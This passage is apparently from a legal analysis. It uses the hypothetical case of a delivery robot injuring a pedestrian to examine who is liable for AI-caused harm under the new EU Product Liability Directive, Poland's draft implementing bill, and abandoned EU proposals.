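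Those who want new legislation disagree about whom it should burden. Widło would make programmers liable for fault, while giving victims some help in proving it, and make those who put AI on the market strictly liable. Consumers who use AI would be liable only for fault, while commercial operators could face strict liability. For injuries to people, he would hold those who market AI strictly liable whether or not the law classes the system as high-risk, and require insurance. In December 2020 the Polish government had recommended fault liability for producers and strict liability for operators, but parliament never enacted it. The courier firm could be strictly liable under either plan. The software company would be strictly liable only under Widło's, and only if the court treated it as a business that markets AI rather than just as a programmer.

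Kubera sees a further problem with any such division, because a user who feeds data into a system or sets its parameters may in effect become its co-producer. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues consider it arbitrary to choose a responsible party in the abstract. They suggest a compensation fund to which every business in the AI supply chain would pay a modest amount, and the operators involved in a particular accident would pay more. The pedestrian could then be compensated before anyone had established why the robot turned left. The supervisory authority, which has the technical expertise and access to the evidence, would pursue the operators' additional contribution.

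## Whom does European law hold liable, and what must the victim prove?

EU law gives the pedestrian a claim against the software company, though existing Polish law may well deny her one. The claim is based on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which replaces the 1985 rules. The directive keeps producers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, but now treats software as a product in its own right and makes defects easier to prove. It does not make anyone liable merely for operating an AI system.

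According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers only products that first reach the market, or enter service, after 9 December 2026. The date of the accident doesn't matter, so if the robot and its software went on sale in November 2026 and the robot swerves in 2029, the old rules still apply.

### Has Poland implemented the directive?

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Poland's official commission on civil law, the Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego, has drafted a bill, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), that would replace the Civil Code's current product rules with a new set beginning with Article 449¹². DLA Piper's *Bill implementing the new EU Directive on liability for defective products* (2026) dates the bill's publication to 27 May 2026. Bankier.pl's *Odszkodowanie za wadliwe oprogramowanie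 i AI. Resort sprawiedliwości zmienia przepisy* (2026) reported on 12 September that it had just gone out to consultation. It was still a draft on 5 October, when Rzeczpospolita's *Biegły oceni, czy korzystanie z AI doprowadziło do depresji* (2026) appeared, and two later news searches found no report of its adoption.

A late statute would matter to the pedestrian because, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A Polish court would have to interpret the existing Code in line with the directive as far as the Code's wording allows. The Code might then cover software, since some Polish scholars already accept certain programs as part of a "movable thing", but a court could hardly read the directive's new rules on evidence into it. If the pedestrian lost for that reason, she could try to claim damages from the Polish state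 for its delay.

The draft keeps the old rules for products marketed before the statute enters into force, which the drafters expected to happen on 9 December. If the statute enters into force in March 2027 with that clause unchanged, products marketed in the three months between those dates would stay under the old rules, contrary to the directive.

### The chain of liable businesses

Several businesses may have contributed to one product. Kopczyński, in *Konstrukcja łańcucha wartości w dyrektywie o odpowiedzialności za produkty wadliwe*, observes that the stages of production are now often physically separate and spread around the world. The directive responds with a list of businesses that a victim can sue, which the Polish draft reproduces:

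| Business | When it is liable for a defective product |
|---|---|
| Producer, including a business that puts its own brand on someone else's product | Whenever it placed the product on the market or put it into service |
| Producer of a component | If its component made the product defective, unless the fault lay in the main producer's design or instructions |
| Business that substantially modifies a product outside the producer's control | As if it were the producer, except for parts the change did not affect |
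| Importer, or the producer's authorised representative | If the producer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company that stores, packs or dispatches the product | If the producer is outside the EU and there is neither an importer nor a representative in the EU |
| Distributor, and some online platforms | If the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor or platform does not name one within a month of her request |

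If the manufacturer sold the robot with the steering software installed, the pedestrian can sue both the manufacturer and the software company, and claim full compensation from either. If the courier firm bought the robot and licensed the software separately, she might have had nobody to sue under the old product rules. Under the new rules she can sue the software company, because those rules treat software as a product.

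She might even be able to sue the courier firm as a producer. The directive counts businesses that make a product for their own use as producers, and the draft makes a producer liable for a product it put into service, even if it never sold it. It is debatable whether installing a licensed program in a bare robot amounts to making a new product, but a firm that assembles forty such robots is likely to face that argument.

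Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. A volunteer who wrote part of the steering code would therefore owe the pedestrian nothing, but a company that built that code into a commercial program would still be liable for the program.

### Which damage counts

Only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The pedestrian can claim for her broken wrist and the earnings she loses because of it. Polish law would also allow her compensation for pain, because it already grants this for bodily injury.

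The directive removes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage. If the fall also cracked a phone that she used for both work and private calls, she could claim for it, since the directive excludes only property used exclusively for business. The shopkeeper still could not claim for the wrecked window display. Data are less protected than phones, because any professional use excludes them.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. gov.pl's *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum to the Polish draft, gives the example of profits lost because investment software malfunctioned. A leak of personal data does not count as destruction or corruption of data. A job applicant cannot claim under the directive merely because a screening program discriminated against her. Much of the harm that AI may do without injuring people or damaging their property therefore falls under other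 laws, if any.

### The claim against the software company

Suppose the software company put its steering program on the market in March 2027, Poland has enacted the draft as it stands, and the robot hits the pedestrian in October. Under the general rule on the burden of proof, which has not changed, she has to prove her damage, a defect in the program, and a causal link between the two. But she gets help with proving the defect and the causal link.

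To decide whether the program is defective, the court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity, recalls and the effect of the product's ability to learn. A defect is not proved merely because a better program exists, or a later and safer version of the same one.

The pedestrian's best argument is a presumption that applies when an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage. A robot that turns and hits someone on an open pavement for no visible reason seems a good example. She must still link the malfunction to the program, but the log contains the command to turn left, and the engineers found the wheels, brakes and sensors sound. The company can rebut the presumption by proving, for instance, that the courier firm entered the wrong settings, but merely raising that possibility would not be enough.

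If the street camera shows a cyclist passing close to the robot just before the turn, the malfunction is no longer obvious, since the robot may have been avoiding him. The pedestrian can then ask the court to order the company to disclose its evidence, provided she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court must weigh both sides' legitimate interests, including trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an accessible and understandable way, so handing over ten thousand pages of decision trees would not be enough.

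If the company disobeys an order to disclose evidence about the defect, the court presumes that the program was defective. This is stronger than the present rule, which lets the judge decide how much weight to give a refusal. But the draft does not let the victim demand documents before she sues, and the courts could not seize them by force. The new procedure also applies only between the parties to the case, so if she sues only the software company, she still needs the general rules of procedure to get the courier firm's maintenance records.

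Even full disclosure may not explain the swerve. The directive then requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the fact in question is likely. Polish law has no presumptions based on the likelihood of the disputed fact itself, so the Polish draft lowers the standard of proof instead. Under the draft, the court "may" treat a likely fact as established after warning the defendant and giving it time to respond. The word "may" is risky because the directive makes the presumption mandatory once the conditions are met.

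The lower standard would help the pedestrian in the 40–40–20 example, because the claim against the software company no longer depends on carelessness. If the judge thinks the program was flawed even in the 20% scenario where nobody was careless, a defect is 60% likely, and the pedestrian has a good chance of winning.

She should have no trouble with causation once she has proved the defect. The court presumes a causal link if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, and a pavement robot that turns without warning typically injures people on foot. The presumption is much harder to use for mental illness. Anna Banaszewska, a lawyer whom Rzeczpospolita interviewed about claims against chatbot makers, expects the question to be whether the system's established dangerous property can usually cause the kind of disorder the claimant has. Psychiatrists would have to answer that, taking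 into account the claimant's earlier health and treatment.

### Learning, updates and the producer's defences

Under the directive, a producer can still raise the defence that the danger arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. The Polish draft treats a producer as having control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through somebody else. A company that maintains its steering program remotely therefore remains responsible for later changes to the program. According to gov.pl's memorandum, a producer also cannot rely on a later change if the product's features made it susceptible to that change.

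The courier firm installed an update three weeks late. Under the directive's preamble, a producer is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. But if the update corrected sudden left turns, the program was probably defective from the start. The firm's delay would then be a second cause of the accident, and the software company would still owe the pedestrian the full amount.

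The company could recover part of that sum from the courier firm. Under Article 441 of the Civil Code, a business that is liable without fault can normally recover everything from one that was at fault. The draft suspends this rule for defective products, so that producers cannot shift the whole cost onto careless operators, and requires the court to divide the loss according to all the circumstances. Under the memorandum, the final burden would generally fall on whoever contributed most to the danger, profited from it and can most easily insure against it. The two businesses may agree on a different division, but no contract can reduce the pedestrian's claim in advance.

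The software company's most useful remaining defence is development risk, under which it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time it gave up control of the program. This would matter most in the blameless 20%. The pedestrian could reply that everyone in the industry knows that learning systems sometimes behave unpredictably, so the danger was discoverable even if this particular turn was not. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how precisely a court describes the defect, which the directive does not settle.

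The victim has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable business. Her claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear.

### What the directive leaves to national law

Suppose the robot turned to avoid a child who had run into its path, and no robot could have avoided both the child and the pedestrian. The program then has no defect, so the software company owes the pedestrian nothing. The courier firm may still be liable under the Polish rules on vehicles or on enterprises driven by natural forces. If neither set of rules applies, she must prove that the firm was careless.

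The directive does not affect such claims, so Poland could make operators of pavement robots strictly liable. Users would remain liable only for their own fault unless parliament decided otherwise. Poland has less freedom over producers' liability, because member states may not depart from the directive in the area it harmonises. A Polish statute making those who market AI strictly liable even without a defect, which Widło's proposal seems to imply, could conflict with that ban.

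### Two abandoned plans

In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a regulation on the liability of operators. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems, which an annex would list, strictly liable and required them to insure themselves. They could have escaped liability only by proving force majeure, not by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of all other AI systems would have had to prove that they were not at fault to avoid liability.

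The resolution capped compensation under strict liability at two million euros for death and injury, and at one million for property damage and certain serious non-material harm. Victims of the same operation of a system had to share the maximum, so the caps would have mattered mainly in large accidents. If ten people each suffered injuries worth 500,000 euros, each would have received 200,000. The caps would have made the risk easier to insure, but would have left victims of the worst accidents without full compensation.

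If the annex had included pavement robots, the pedestrian would have had to prove only that the courier firm operated the robot and that its operation injured her. She would have won even in the case of the child.

In September 2022 the Commission took a more cautious approach and proposed the AI Liability Directive, which kept fault as the basis of liability and did not impose general strict liability on operators. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes its two main tools as a presumption of causality that the defendant could rebut and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

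The presumption covered the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The pedestrian would first have had to show that the courier firm had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to install safety updates. She would also have had to show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's turn, and that the turn injured her. The court could then have presumed that the breach caused the turn, which is the step that an AI system's opacity makes hardest to prove in an ordinary fault claim. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

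Under the proposal, a careful courier firm would still not have been liable, so the victim would have been helped less than under the 2020 plan. But the proposal would have covered more than the new Product Liability Directive. It applied to careless operators and users as well as producers, and to harm that national law recognises but the product rules exclude, such as discrimination.

In its 2025 work programme, published that February, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Poland, which then held the Council presidency, had wanted to continue work on it. The Parliament's committees were also divided. The European Parliament records that its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and wanted the legal affairs committee to recommend rejecting it. The withdrawal became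 official in October 2025.

### Producers or operators?

European law now places most of its harmonised liability for AI on producers. Scholars at the European Law Institute (ELI) had worked on the product rules before the Commission published its proposals. Christian Twigg-Flesner wrote guiding principles for ELI in 2021. In 2022 ELI answered a Commission consultation in a response by Bernhard Koch, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, Piotr Machnikowski, Pascal Pichonnaz, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, Twigg-Flesner and Christiane Wendehorst. Zoll is not listed as an author. ELI also published its own draft of a revised directive that year. The final directive covers software and damage to data, and takes account of a producer's influence on a digital product after sale, as ELI had wanted.

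Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, favours concentrating liability on producers and criticised the Parliament's plan in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His main argument is that producers control how autonomous systems behave. A human driver decides when to brake, but the producer of an autonomous system makes that decision in advance for every machine that runs its program. If liability is meant to prevent accidents, he argues, it should fall on the business that can redesign the program. The courier firm can keep the robot clean and charged but cannot change how it recognises pedestrians.

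An expert group appointed by the Commission had recommended in 2019 that operators should be strictly liable too if their technology creates an increased risk to others. One of its examples was AI-driven robots in public spaces. Strict liability helps an injured pedestrian, who knows at once whom to sue and need not prove a defect. It is also justified by the operator's control over where and when its robots run, which Wagner underrates. Even an excellent program will cause some accidents, and an operator that pays for them has a reason to keep its robots off a pavement when it is crowded.

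Wagner's side can answer that strict liability for operators makes two businesses insure against the same accident, and that producers could charge more for dangerous uses. The second argument holds only if the software company knows where its program runs and is liable for accidents even when there is no defect. The directive does not impose such liability. The objection to operator liability is much stronger for a family with a robot lawnmower, because the family has little influence on the risk beyond deciding when to switch the machine on and is in a weak position to negotiate with the producer after an accident.

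In September 2024, the Parliament's research service published a study that considered combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the AI proposal with a regulation on all software. Such a regulation would avoid disputes about whether a steering program counts as AI, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays when the program works as it should and somebody is hurt.
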